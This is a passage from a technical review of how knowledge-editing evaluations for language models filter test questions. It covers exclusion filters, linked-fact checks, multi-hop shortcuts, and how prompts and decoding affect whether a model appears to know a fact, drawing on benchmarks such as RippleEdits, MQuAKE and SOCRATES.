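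Before any training, Dai and colleagues asked six base models 1,000 randomly chosen single-fact questions from each database. The models correctly answered 3.8 to 4.9 per cent of the biomedical questions and 5.0 to 6.0 per cent of the academic ones, and the larger models did no better than the smaller ones. Dai and colleagues take this as confirmation that the facts were new to the models.

A low average is good enough for most purposes, but it still leaves some facts in the sample that the model already knew. At 5 per cent, that is about 50 of every 1,000. Each test question of the mecasermin type depends on two facts, so if prior knowledge is spread at random, the chance that the model knew at least one of them is 1 − 0.95², or almost 10 per cent. The spot check also covers only single facts, so it gives no baseline for the combined questions. That baseline matters because the models scored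 so low on them. After training on 1,000 academic facts, Qwen2.5-1.5B could recall 99.1 per cent of them but answered only 4.6 per cent of the combined questions. If the base model could already answer 2 per cent of those, prior knowledge could account for over two fifths of the score.

Dai and colleagues were stricter in their patching experiments, where they copied the model's internal representation of an entity from one layer to another to see whether the model would then answer a question it had failed. They state that they dropped every case in which the base model could already answer either the single-fact questions or the combined one. Their detailed protocol describes only the check on single-fact questions, and only for runs that taught the model the facts behind a single question. It is less clear how they applied the rule to the larger runs with 1,000 facts. Even so, prior knowledge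 is unlikely to explain their main finding, because they compared the same model with and without patching. Patching raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on the academic questions from 4.6 to 28.6 per cent.

### Facts that should stay as they were

The exclusion filter is only for questions whose answers should change. Other questions, such as "Who is Clara's mother?", test whether the edit did any damage. Applying the filter to them would remove every question the unedited model can answer and leave only questions about facts it never knew, which an edit cannot damage.

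For questions about neighbouring facts, the evaluator needs to do the opposite and keep only those the unedited model answers correctly. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) applies this rule to CounterFact, so its unedited models score 100 per cent on these questions and any later shortfall is damage from the edit. Without this filter, the baseline is lower (83 per cent for unedited GPT-J), and part of the shortfall measured after an edit was already there before it.

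After 1,000 edits with ROME, Llama 3 answered none of the neighbouring questions correctly, although it had known all of them before. A filter that excluded questions the model already answered would have hidden this collapse, because the model would have scored zero on the remaining questions before the edits and presumably about zero after them. But a good preservation score means little without the other scores. An editing method called NSE preserved 99.5 per cent of the neighbouring facts in Qwen2.5 but installed none of the new ones.

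Park and colleagues also require the model to give the true, original answer about a fact before they edit it. For a counterfactual edit, this has the same effect as the exclusion filter, because a model that names the true object does not name the false one and so scores zero against the new answer. Whether a correct answer before the edit is a reason to keep or drop a question therefore depends on whether the evaluator scored it against the original answer or the new one.

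The opposite rule failed on zsRE because Llama 3 tends to answer the dataset's questions in full sentences, which often begin with a word like "the", while the answer key contains only a name. When Park and colleagues required exact matches, including on the neighbouring questions, only 144 of 19,086 cases were left. They dropped the filter for this dataset and instead counted a fact as preserved if the model gave an identical answer before and after the edit.

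Counting every unchanged answer as preserved requires no answer key, but it also treats a change to a wrong answer as damage. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) found that wrong answers are much less stable than correct ones. On zsRE, a model kept about 96 per cent of its correct answers after an update to another fact, but only about 75 per cent of its incorrect ones. If half of the model's answers were initially correct, counting every unchanged answer would give a preservation score of about 86 per cent, while counting only the correct ones would give about 96. A model that knows less will therefore seem more damaged by the same edit, unless the evaluator reports correct and incorrect answers separately.

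## Checking that the model knows the linked fact

A wrong answer after an edit can be misleading if it comes from a gap in the model's other knowledge. Such an answer is a false failure. Suppose an edited model correctly names Maria as Anna's mother but cannot name Anna's sibling. If the model never learned that Ben is Maria's child, it could not have worked out the answer from the edit, so its wrong answer is not evidence that the edit failed.

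Evaluators remove such cases with a linked-fact check. Before the edit, they ask the model "Who is Maria's child?" and keep the question about Anna's sibling only if the model answers "Ben".

The model may also have a linked fact that differs from the answer key. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a person's university determines the person's location. If the model places the university in a different city from the key, it will name that city, and the test will mark it wrong even though it correctly combined the new fact with what it knows.

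Models sometimes lack even well-known facts. Zhong and colleagues built MQuAKE from the 20 per cent of entities with the most links in Wikipedia, but Shi found that three models of seven to eight billion parameters knew only 86 to 91 per cent of the second facts in MQuAKE's two-hop chains. When a model did not know the second fact, even a perfect edit would not have let it reason its way to the answer.

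### The conditions in RippleEdits

Cohen and colleagues set two conditions for including a question in their evaluation:

- Before the edit, the model "successfully generates the original objects for the test queries".
- After the edit, the model gives the new object when asked for the edited fact directly.

If the model does not name Maria as Anna's mother after the edit, the edit failed, and the evaluator drops all the questions that depend on the edited fact.

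The phrase "original objects" is harder to interpret. In the same passage, Cohen and colleagues write that they use only test questions the model answered correctly before the edit. For the question about Anna's sibling, this could mean any of three things:

- The unedited model answers "Ben". The evaluator would then keep only questions that the model can answer without the edit, and the no-edit baseline would be 100 per cent.
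- The unedited model names the sibling Anna had before the edit, say Paul. This shows that the model knew something about Anna's family, but not that it knows who Maria's child is.
- The unedited model names Ben as Maria's child. This is the linked-fact check.

Their example fits only the linked-fact check, because they ask for the new mother's children before they ask about new siblings. The scores also make it unlikely that they kept only questions the model could already answer. After ROME edits, GPT-J correctly answered 5.5 per cent of the logical generalization questions about popular subjects. If it had answered all of them correctly before, changing a single fact with ROME would have made almost all of those answers wrong.

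The released data resolve this question by including separate condition queries. Shi counts a test only if the unedited model answers its condition queries correctly. If a test has several queries, the data also specify whether all of them must succeed or just one.

What the unedited model needs to know depends on the type of question. The table's entries are inferences from how Cohen and colleagues construct each of their six types. The edit is again "Anna's mother is Maria", except in the Preservation row, which needs a relation with several values.

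| Question type | Example | What the model must know before the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Anna's sibling? | Ben is Maria's child |
| Compositionality I (edited fact first) | What is the profession of Anna's mother? | Maria's profession |
| Compositionality II (edited fact last) | Who is the mother of Tom's wife? | Tom's wife is Anna |
| Subject aliasing | Who is the mother of Annie, as Anna is also known? | Annie and Anna are the same person |
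| Preservation | After Prince gains a new sibling, who is his other sibling? | Tyka Nelson is Prince's sister |
| Relation specificity | When was Anna born? | Anna's date of birth |

Preservation and Relation Specificity test whether old facts survive the edit, and the required fact is also the answer to the test question. The statement about questions "answered correctly" before the edit is therefore literally true for these two types. For logical generalization and both kinds of compositionality, the question the model has to answer before the edit is different from the test question.

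To test subject aliasing, Cohen and colleagues take other names for the subject from Wikidata and use them to ask the model for the edited fact again, so the test involves no second triple. They do not describe how they check that the model recognises these names.

Questions about logical generalization also depend on a rule, in this case that another child of one's mother is a sibling. Neither condition tests whether the model accepts this rule, but a procedure from Dong and colleagues could. They turn rules about topics such as family and nationality into sentences and ask the model to rate each one on a five-level scale that includes "True", "Sometimes True" and "Uncertain". They use the ratings to choose additional edits, but an evaluator could use them to identify questions that depend on a rule the model rejects.

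A model that passes the check may still lose the linked fact during the edit. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tests for this by asking GPT-J for the unedited fact again after the edit. The test set has 240 two-hop questions in which the edited fact comes first and 359 in which it comes second. An evaluator should report these losses but keep the affected questions. If ROME makes the model forget who Maria's child is, dropping the sibling question would hide that damage.

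Dropping failed edits has a similar drawback, because each method is then scored on a different set of questions. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the benchmark's check on the edited fact and warns that, for this reason, its raw scores are not a controlled comparison.

### The recall rule in MQuAKE

Zhong and colleagues apply the check when they build the dataset. They keep a chain of two to four true facts only if GPT-J can recall every fact in it. To test recall of a fact, they give the model eight worked examples with the same relation, which also show the expected form of the answer. For instance, the prompt names the developers of Telegram, iTunes and six other products, and GPT-J then has to name Valve as the developer of SteamOS.

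Next, they replace one or more facts with false ones and follow the chain to its new answer. GPT-J must also be able to recall every unedited fact in the new chain, and the new answer must differ from the old one.

One of their chains starts with the film *WALL-E*. Its creator is Andrew Stanton, his employer is Pixar, and Pixar has its headquarters in Emeryville. The edits make James Watt the creator of *WALL-E* and move the headquarters of the University of Glasgow to Beijing. Since Watt worked for that university, the city at the end of the chain changes from Emeryville to Beijing. GPT-J had to know all three original facts and who employed Watt, which is the only unedited fact in the new chain.

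MQuAKE's rule is stricter than the linked-fact check in RippleEdits. Suppose Anna's original mother is Elena, and Elena's other child is Paul. MQuAKE's rule would require GPT-J to know that Anna's mother is Elena, that Elena's child is Paul and that Maria's child is Ben, while the RippleEdits check would require only the last of these.

Checking the original facts also excludes edits the model already has, since a model that names Elena (the original answer) as Anna's mother does not name Maria (the edited one). But the rule does not exclude multi-hop questions the model can already answer, because the requirement that the old and new answers differ applies only to the answer key.

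The rule also covers only GPT-J. Vicuna-7B, the other model that Zhong and colleagues edited, could recall the whole original chain in 62.4 per cent of cases. That figure overstates the problem after editing, when the model needs the facts in the new chain instead. After ROME edits, Vicuna could state all of those facts in 92.1 per cent of cases, presumably because the edits had supplied many of them. It still answered only 6.9 per cent of the multi-hop questions correctly, so missing facts can explain only a small part of its failures.

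The same comparison for GPT-J separates methods that fail for different reasons. With ROME, the model could state every fact in the new chain in 84.6 per cent of cases but correctly answered only 7.4 per cent of the multi-hop questions. Even if all its correct answers came from those cases, it succeeded in less than 9 per cent of them. With fine-tuning, the model could state every fact in only 26.5 per cent of cases, so missing facts could explain most of its failures.

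### Why an evaluator needs both filters

Researchers use the term "filtering" for both the exclusion filter, which guards against false passes, and the linked-fact check, which guards against false failures.

| | The model knows that Ben is Maria's child | The model does not know this |
|---|---|---|
| **It cannot name Ben as Anna's sibling before the edit** | A clean test: the model has the linked fact but not the answer | A wrong answer may be a false failure, and a right one probably did not come from combining the two facts |
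| **It already names Ben as Anna's sibling** | A right answer is a false pass | A right answer is a false pass, and the model probably did not reach it through Maria |

Only the top left cell gives a clean test. Using only the linked-fact check keeps the whole left column, including questions the model can answer without the edit.

This can easily happen in the running example, since a model can learn that Ben is Anna's brother without learning who Anna's mother is. If the model also knows that Ben is Maria's child, the question passes the linked-fact check, and after the edit the answer "Ben" would count as a successful inference from the new fact.

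The two kinds of knowledge are likely to occur together, since a model that has read a lot about a family will tend to know more of its relationships. Using only one filter can therefore make the other problem worse. Suppose a set of 100 questions divides up like this:

| | Linked fact known | Linked fact not known | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not answered before the edit | 42 | 38 | 80 |
| Answered before the edit | 18 | 2 | 20 |
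| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Without the edit, the model answers 20 per cent of the questions correctly, which is the no-edit baseline. The linked-fact check leaves 60 questions, of which the model could already answer 18, so the baseline rises to 30 per cent. The exclusion filter alone removes the questions the model could already answer and leaves 80, but the share with an unknown linked fact rises from 40 to 48 per cent. Applying both leaves 42 questions that the model could not already answer and whose linked facts it knows.

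For counterfactual edits, the overlap should usually be smaller. If Maria is not really Anna's mother, articles about the two families give the model no basis for connecting Anna with Ben. But the overlap can be almost complete when the old and new objects share a property. For example, suppose an edit makes London the capital of France, and the question asks which continent the capital of France is on. Practically every model passes the linked-fact check, because it knows that London is in Europe. But it can also answer the question without the edit, because Paris is in Europe too.

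### When a known fact is a reason to drop the question

A correct answer before the edit is a reason to keep a question only if it shows that the model knows a fact it needs in addition to the edited one. If the fact follows from the edit and the model already knew it, that is a reason to drop the question.

The clearest cases with no linked fact to check are questions that ask for the edit in reverse, such as "Who is Maria's child?" with the expected answer "Anna". A model that answers "Anna" before the edit already has the new information.

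If an evaluator kept only the questions of this kind that the model answered correctly before the edit, every remaining pass would be false. The linked-fact check is harmless if evaluators apply it only to facts that the edit does not imply.

Whether a fact is linked or implied depends on the edit. The fact that Ben is Maria's child is linked to the edit "Anna's mother is Maria", so the model should already know it. If the edit is instead "Ben's mother is Maria", the same fact is implied, because it is the edit in reverse, and the model should not know it before the edit.

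The same answer can give reasons both to keep a question and to drop it. Suppose an evaluator asks the unedited model for Maria's children, and it answers "Anna and Ben". This answer would pass the linked-fact check that Cohen and colleagues use, which is a text search, because it contains "Ben". But it also shows that the model already connects Anna with Maria. An evaluator who wants to test reasoning from a newly learned fact should therefore search the answer for "Anna" as well, and drop the question if the name appears. The second search matters mainly when the edited fact is true, as in the benchmark's recent subset, because a model is unlikely to have learned the reverse of an invented fact.

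### How much the check changes the scores

Dong and colleagues compared four versions of the RippleEdits questions about popular subjects. The first was the original set. For the second, they removed questions whose linked fact the model could not supply. For the third, they changed the answer key to match the model's own version of the linked fact, so "Paul" would be correct if the model gave Paul as Maria's child. For the fourth, they stated the linked fact in the prompt.

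They edited Llama-3-8B with MEMIT-Merge, a variant of MEMIT, with and without their own addition, ChainEdit. ChainEdit prompts the model for the linked fact, then adds the conclusion as a second edit. In the running example, it would prompt the model for Maria's child and then add "Anna's sibling is Ben". The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Two-hop" combines the two kinds of compositionality.

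| Version of the questions | Logical generalization, plain | Logical generalization, with ChainEdit | Two-hop, plain | Two-hop, with ChainEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.3 | 61.5 | 33.2 | 39.5 |
| Unknown linked facts removed | 19.5 | 71.0 | 34.6 | 42.8 |
| Key matched to the model | 19.6 | 65.8 | 30.7 | 38.5 |
| Linked fact in the prompt | 33.1 | 67.6 | 68.4 | 69.9 |

For the plain editor, removing questions whose linked fact the model didn't know barely changed the score. The model failed about four in five logical generalization questions even when it knew the linked fact, so missing linked facts were not the main cause of failure. With ChainEdit, the same filter raised the score by 9.5 points, probably because ChainEdit builds its second edit from the model's own linked fact. If the model wrongly gives Paul as Maria's child, ChainEdit installs Paul as Anna's sibling, which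 is wrong under the original answer key.

A simple model explains why the check matters more for the better method. Let k be the share of questions whose linked fact the model knows, and c the method's success rate on those questions. If the method never succeeds without the linked fact, then

score on all questions = k × c

score after the linked-fact check = c

difference = (1 − k) × c

With k = 0.9, the check adds 2 points to the score of a method that succeeds 20 per cent of the time and 8 points to the score of one that succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Unfiltered questions therefore understate the difference between good and bad methods.

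In this model, the check can never lower a score, but in practice it sometimes did. With LoRA edits to the same Llama model, logical generalization fell from 23.7 to 17.2 per cent when Dong and colleagues removed unknown linked facts. The edited model seems to have done better on questions whose linked fact it could not supply, so it probably reached at least some of its correct answers without reasoning from that fact.

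Stating the linked fact in the prompt doubled the plain editor's two-hop score, from 33.2 to 68.4 per cent. But when the edited fact comes first in the question's chain, the linked fact contains the answer. A model that reads "Maria's child is Ben" just before a question about Anna's sibling may only be repeating the name. Dong and colleagues noticed a related problem with aliases, where the added text makes the answer trivial to extract. All the scores in this comparison come from edited models, so measuring how many answers were copied would require giving the unedited model the same prompts.

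Shi used the official condition queries on 273 edits about popular subjects and found that models often fail even when they know the linked fact. For questions in which the edited fact comes first, the check left 572 tests for Qwen2.5-7B, 644 for Llama-3-8B and 573 for Qwen3-8B. After plain fine-tuning, the models answered 30, 26 and 28 per cent of these correctly. CaKE, which trains the model on additional practice questions for each edit, scored 31, 29 and 29 per cent. Shi's own method, LEGIBLE, trains the model to represent a phrase such as "Anna's mother" internally as it represents "Maria", and scored 63, 49 and 56 per cent.

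### Chains the model could already follow

A model can know two facts and still be unable to combine them. Unedited GPT-J could recall every fact in MQuAKE's original chains but still failed most of the multi-hop questions, even though Zhong and colleagues gave it credit for correctly answering any of three wordings of a question. A model that fails after an edit may therefore be unable to follow that kind of chain, whether the facts are old or new.

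Shi addresses this with a stricter condition on 213 two-hop questions from MQuAKE, in which the first fact is edited and the second is not. Shi keeps a question only if the unedited model could answer it with its original facts. In the running example, the unedited model would have to name Paul as Anna's sibling, by way of Elena. After the edit, the correct answer is Ben. Shi calls the score on the remaining questions "composition retention" because it measures how often a model can still combine the two facts after an edit replaces the first.

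The unedited models answered 54, 51 and 52 per cent of the original questions, so the condition leaves roughly 110 questions for each model. The table gives the share of correct answers after editing.

| Method | All 213 questions: Qwen2.5 / Llama-3 / Qwen3 | Only chains the unedited model could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.30 / 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.37 / 0.35 / 0.37 |
| CaKE | 0.27 / 0.34 / 0.31 | 0.32 / 0.38 / 0.37 |
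| AlphaEdit | 0.53 / 0.46 / 0.48 | 0.61 / 0.60 / 0.66 |
| LEGIBLE | 0.71 / 0.62 / 0.63 | 0.81 / 0.68 / 0.78 |

The condition rules out a general inability to answer such questions as the main reason for the poor results. After fine-tuning, the models failed more than 60 per cent of the questions that they had answered correctly with their old facts. They could still recall the new fact 97 to 100 per cent of the time when asked for it directly, so the difficulty must lie mostly in using it to answer other questions. A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, had the same difficulty. After fine-tuning, it correctly answered 42 per cent of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

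The condition also removes many of the cases that an exclusion filter would remove, since a model that names Paul before the edit has normally not named Ben.

But it does not replace the linked-fact check. A model that gets from Anna to Elena to Paul may still not know that Maria's child is Ben. The models lacked 9 to 14 per cent of the second facts, so some of the remaining failures could be false failures. To identify these, an evaluator would also have to ask the unedited model who Maria's child is.

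The condition also removes some valid tests. A model may fail the original question only because it doesn't know Elena's other child, even though it knows everything it needs about Maria. Shi's averages show that this is common. On Qwen2.5, LEGIBLE correctly answered 71 per cent of all the questions and 81 per cent of those the unedited model could follow, which made up 54 per cent of the total. It must therefore have answered about 59 per cent of the others, since (0.71 − 0.54 × 0.81) / 0.46 ≈ 0.59. For fine-tuning, the same calculation gives about 22 per cent. An evaluator who reports only the stricter score leaves these successes out.

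The number of chains that meet the condition also depends on how answers are marked. Shi normally accepts an answer to either of two wordings of the question if the right name appears anywhere in it. A stricter version requires the name in the first clause and rejects answers that also mention the bridge entity. Under that rule, the unedited models' scores fall from 54, 51 and 52 per cent to 35, 30 and 37 per cent, so about a third of the chains they seemed able to follow would no longer qualify.

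## Shortcuts and guesses that the linked-fact check misses

A model can recall every fact in a chain and still produce the answer without combining them. It may output Ben as Anna's sibling only because its training text often mentioned the two together, and the linked-fact check does not detect this.

A shortcut is a way of answering a question without using the facts it is meant to combine. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds. Its example question is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year the actress Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, and the United States hosted the Games that year.

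- A subject-answer shortcut leads straight from the name in the question to the answer. Johansson is American, so many texts that have nothing to do with the Olympics mention her together with the United States.
- A relation-answer shortcut ignores the name and gives a common answer to that sort of question. "United States" is a good guess whenever a question asks for a country.

A model can also guess the answer from part of a name. A model that has never read about the University of Washington can still guess which country the university is in, and therefore that country's national anthem.

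A shortcut's effect on a test of an edit depends on which answer it leads to. Suppose again that Anna's original mother is Elena, whose other child is Paul. A shortcut from Anna to Paul can hide a successful edit, because the model keeps answering "Paul" even though it has learned that Maria is the mother. A shortcut from Anna to Ben creates a false pass if it already works before the edit. Research on shortcuts in edited models began with shortcuts to the old answer, which make editing methods look worse than they are.

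### Old answers after an edit

Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, took 3,000 chains from MQuAKE (1,000 each of two, three and four facts) and counted how often each chain's first subject and original final answer occur together in Wikipedia. More than two thirds of the pairs occurred together at least once, and some over 10,000 times. For the question about the citizenship of Twitter's chief executive, "Twitter" and "United States of America" occurred together 35,435 times. For a question that leads from the musician Jerry Rivers to his country's head of state, "Jerry Rivers" and "Donald Trump" never occurred together.

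These counts show where a shortcut could have formed, but a model doesn't necessarily use it. The pair "Rhode Island" and "English" has the highest count among the published examples, 42,754, but in many of those texts "English" presumably refers to something other than the language spoken there.

Ju and colleagues then edited GPT-J and Llama-2-7B with ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which trains a second network to compute the weight changes. They asked each multi-hop question in three wordings and sorted the failures into three classes:

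- The model gets at least one of the single facts wrong.
- The model gets every single fact right but gives the old final answer.
- The model gets every single fact right but gives some other wrong answer.

They call the second class shortcut failures and attribute about 20 per cent of all failures to it. Models returned the old answer to at least one wording in 15 to 24 per cent of all cases, depending on the model and method, and to all three wordings in 9 to 12 per cent. A case can count in more than one class if its wordings fail in different ways. Among only the cases where the model knew each individual fact, it returned the old answer at least once in 24 to 37 per cent. The linked-fact check would have kept all of these cases.

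### Does an old answer prove a shortcut?

Ju and colleagues reason that a model that knows all the new facts and still gives the old result must have stored that result separately. Their evidence is that the cases where the model gave the old answer to all three wordings had the highest co-occurrence counts. But frequent pairs also differ in other ways. After editing with ROME, Llama-2 gave the old answer more often than average for pairs that occurred together more than ten times (32 against 24 per cent), but it also gave the correct new answer more often (18 against 12 per cent). The model may just make fewer random errors on well-known subjects.

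Another possible explanation is that the model follows the chain but goes through the old bridge entity. After the edit, it answers "Maria" when asked for Anna's mother. In a longer question, however, the phrase "Anna's mother" may still produce an internal representation of Elena, and the second step then leads from Elena to Paul. The model can make this mistake without a direct link between Anna and Paul, and it would still pass every test of a single fact.

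Shi tested this by intervening inside fine-tuned models. On 213 two-hop questions in which the first fact was edited, Shi replaced the representation of the bridge with the one the unedited model forms when it reads the new entity's name. On Qwen2.5, this raised the share of correct answers from 21–28 per cent to about 55 per cent. Inserting the representation of the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20 per cent correct answers. If the old answers had come from a fixed link between the subject and the answer, changing the bridge should have made little difference.

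In one of Shi's examples, an edit moved the origin of gelato to Portugal. When asked for the capital of the country where gelato originated, the fine-tuned version of the model still answered "Rome", but the version edited with LEGIBLE, which targets the bridge, answered "Lisbon". Both versions started with the same associations between gelato and Rome, so those associations were not strong enough to override an edit that reached the bridge.

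The position of the edit matters too. With AlphaEdit, which changes weights directly, Shi's three models answered 30 to 58 per cent of two-hop questions correctly when only the first fact was edited, but 6 to 12 per cent when only the second was. A shortcut from the first subject to the old answer skips the middle of the chain, so it should persist about equally after either edit. The difference is relevant to the 20 per cent figure because ROME and MEMIT also change weights directly, and most of the MQuAKE cases include an edit at the end of the chain. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA*, found that the object of an edited fact is also the final answer in 1,852 of the 3,000 cases.

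Ju and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcuts by zeroing the neurons that contributed most to the original answer, for pairs that occurred together more than ten times. On Llama-2, the share of cases with old answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, but the share with a correct answer changed by only −1 to +3 points. These results don't show whether shortcuts caused the old answers, because neurons that promote "Paul" would do so whether the model reached him directly or through Elena.

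Associations from training make some facts harder to change. *LMEnt* (2025) is a set of tools for tracing a model's knowledge back to its training data. Its experiment on prompt edits placed a false statement, such as "The capital of France is Rome", before the matching question. Models adopted the false answer most readily when the subject and the original answer had rarely occurred together in training. The experiment tested only single facts, so it provides no estimate for chains. The figure of about 20 per cent is best treated as a rough upper limit on the failures caused by a direct link to the old answer.

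### How SOCRATES removes shortcuts

Yang, Kassner and colleagues built a dataset called SOCRATES to measure how often unedited models combine two facts when no shortcut is available. The model has to answer directly, without first writing down the bridge entity.

1. **Choosing the facts.** They paired Wikidata facts that are well known separately but unlikely to appear in combination. They also dropped pairs with an obvious second connection. The Johansson question fails here, because she was born in the country that hosted the Games.
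2. **Removing clues in names.** For questions that depend on where a university is or where a person was born, they asked two other language models to guess the country from the name alone. If either guessed correctly, they dropped the question. The International Graduate School of English stayed in, since it is in South Korea. About 100,000 questions were left after these two steps.
3. **Removing pairs that occur together.** Most companies do not publish their training data, so the researchers searched a substitute, or proxy corpus, of about 4.8 billion documents from six public collections. They dropped a question if any name for its subject appeared in the same document as any name for its answer. This left about 32,000 questions. They then thinned out those about years, which far outnumbered the rest, and ended up with 7,232.
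4. **Withholding part of the question.** This step is repeated for each model. The researchers ask the question with "the person" in place of the name, and again with the whole reference to the person's birth left out. If the model answers the full question correctly but also gets one of these partial versions right, they exclude the question as guessable.

The third step guards against subject-answer shortcuts and the fourth against relation-answer shortcuts. The researchers also exclude correct answers in which the model named the bridge first or listed several candidates. They then score each model only on questions for which it knows both single facts.

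They adapted the partial-question test from Biran and colleagues, who also tried leaving out the first relation while keeping the subject. Their Lennon example then becomes "The spouse of Imagine is". If the model still answers "Yoko Ono", it may have used the song title alone. Dropping such questions removed between 10 and 14 per cent of the 82,020 questions in Biran and colleagues' dataset, depending on the model.

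Yang, Kassner and colleagues tested 41 models, all from 2024 or earlier, and the best answered only about 8 per cent of the eligible SOCRATES questions correctly. Accuracy varied widely by question type. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o answered 83 and 85 per cent correctly when the bridge was a country, but only 7 and 6 per cent when it was a year. On average, models scored about three times as high on a comparison set that had nearly the same mix of questions but none of the safeguards.

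The researchers also examined an earlier dataset, Compositional Celebrities. For 7,415 of its 8,693 questions, or 85 per cent, the subject and answer occurred together in at least one document of Dolma, a public training collection. These questions are open to a shortcut, but models could be using one on far fewer of them, since a single shared document among more than four billion would hardly teach a model to connect two names. The threefold difference in scores is better evidence that shortcuts matter, although it reflects the combined effect of all the safeguards.

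The proxy corpus seems to have missed little. For the questions with a country as the bridge, the researchers also dropped every pair that Google Search found on the same page. In the five models with enough questions left, this lowered the score by an average of only 3 per cent relative to its previous value. For OLMo 7B, whose training data is public, they searched the training sequences themselves. They found 110 questions for which the model had known both facts at some point, had never seen the subject and answer together, and did not seem to be guessing. It answered 13 of them correctly at some point in training, so even a small model can sometimes combine facts without a shortcut.

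### Applying these steps to edited models

SOCRATES tests unedited models, where each question has one correct answer. An edit adds a second answer to consider and may also create new associations.

| Step in SOCRATES | What changes in a test of an edit |
|---|---|
| The model must know both single facts | The evaluator checks the linked fact before the edit and the edited fact after it |
| Drop pairs that occur together in training text | The search has to cover the new answer (Anna with Ben), and the text used to make the edit as well as the proxy corpus |
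| Drop names that give the answer away | The clue that matters most is one that points to the new answer |
| Withhold part of the question | The evaluator puts the partial question to the edited model as well as the unedited one |

Ju and colleagues searched only for the original answers. In the Twitter case, the edit makes Jack Dorsey a citizen of Latvia, so an evaluator worried about false passes would search for "Twitter" with "Latvia". Such pairs should be rare when the edited fact is false, unless the new answer is something as common as "English". Dropping pairs like Anna and Paul removes questions on which an old association may hide a successful edit, so it would probably raise the score without removing any false passes.

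The partial-question test needs a question that states both steps, such as "Who is the other child of Anna's mother?" rather than "Who is Anna's sibling?" Removing the name gives "Who is the other child of the mother?", and removing the first relation gives "Who is the other child of Anna?" If the edited model answers "Ben" to either, the same answer to the full question is doubtful evidence that it used the edited fact. Asking only the unedited model could miss a weak association. Before the edit, the route through Elena may make "Paul" the most likely answer and "Ben" the second most likely. If the edit disrupts that route without establishing a new one, "Ben" may become the most likely answer.

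A model may answer a partial question correctly without a shortcut, by supplying the missing words itself. Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested this on edited models in *CaKE*. They selected questions that Llama-3-8B could answer with the first relation left out, such as one about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. They then edited the first fact with AlphaEdit, and the model gave the new answer to about 65 per cent of the questions. A fixed link from the subject to the old answer would have survived the edit, so most of these questions did not depend on one. An evaluator who drops every question the test flags will therefore lose many valid ones.

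Swapping the subject detects a relation-answer shortcut more directly. Shi replaced the subject with another that leads to a different bridge and found that unedited Qwen2.5-7B repeated the original answer on 7.9 per cent of questions. In the running example, a model that also names Ben as Clara's sibling is probably not using any stored facts about Anna.

### Associations that the edit creates

No test of the unedited model can detect a shortcut that the edit creates. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, looked for such shortcuts with negated questions. For example, after an edit that made English the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux, they had the model complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". They tested nine methods that change the weights directly on Llama-3-8B. The edited model completed the negated sentence with the new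 object in 67 to 77 per cent of cases on a version of CounterFact, and in 52 to 65 per cent on MQuAKE. They also edited the model with the negated sentence and then asked the ordinary question. The model answered with the object that the edit had denied in 76 to 86 per cent of cases on CounterFact.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the edit mostly links the subject to the new object, with little regard to the words between them. The reversed experiment is the stronger evidence, because even an unedited model may handle "is not" badly when completing a sentence about a fact it has learned. The effect also depends on the data, since on a fourth dataset, WikiCounterfact, the edited models answered only 4 to 8 per cent of negated questions with the new object.

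An edit of this kind would strongly link Anna to Maria. The link would not help with the sibling question, where "Maria" is wrong, but it could lead the model to answer "Who is the mother of Tom's wife?" correctly without having learned that Maria is anyone's mother. That answer would be poor evidence that the model can use the new fact, though it would not be a false pass.

When a prompt contains the edited facts, a model may simply copy an answer from it. Wu and colleagues reported that RAE, a method that retrieves edited facts for the prompt, correctly answered 79 per cent of 3,000 questions. It answered 95 per cent of the 1,852 whose answer is an edited object, which implies about 53 per cent of the others. Copying could explain part of this gap, but the other questions are also harder, because the model has to supply the last fact itself. Wu and colleagues added irrelevant facts to the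 prompt to see whether methods relied on copying. RAE's score fell by 10 points on the 1,852 questions and by 11 on the full set, so the drop was not specific to questions that could be answered by copying.

Fine-tuning text can reveal the answer to a test question even when that answer is not the edited object. Shi searched this text for the answers to the 213 two-hop questions and found 31 of them in the edit sentences or their paraphrases. One paraphrase, for example, asked "which Asian country", which helps with a later question about the continent. Leaving out these 31 questions lowered the score of plain fine-tuning from 30 per cent to between 20 and 22 per cent on the three models. They made up 15 per cent of the set but must have accounted for about 40 per cent of plain fine-tuning's correct answers. LEGIBLE's scores fell by only 5 or 6 points.

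## Deciding whether a model already knows a fact

The exclusion filter and the linked-fact check both depend on determining whether the unedited model knows a fact. The evaluator asks the model a question and a program marks the answer, and either step can go wrong. If this process misses a fact the model knows, the exclusion filter keeps a question that can lead to a false pass, and the linked-fact check throws out a good question.

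### How the prompt changes the answer

Evaluators often put a few worked examples, or demonstrations, before a question to show the form of the answer. MQuAKE's recall test uses eight. The choice of demonstrations can decide whether the model gets the fact right. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested Google's PaLM 2-S with ten sets of four demonstrations. When asked for the capital of Toledo District, in Belize, the model correctly answered "Punta Gorda" with some sets but gave "Belmopan", the national capital, with others. Nearly a quarter of their questions had mixed results like this, so a test with only one set could have found the model either right or wrong on them.

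Those answers came from greedy decoding, in which the program always takes the model's most likely next token. The program can also sample, drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities. When PaLM 2-S was asked what kind of work Scott McGrew does, greedy decoding produced answers such as "film director" and "actor", but sampling sometimes produced the correct answer, "journalist".

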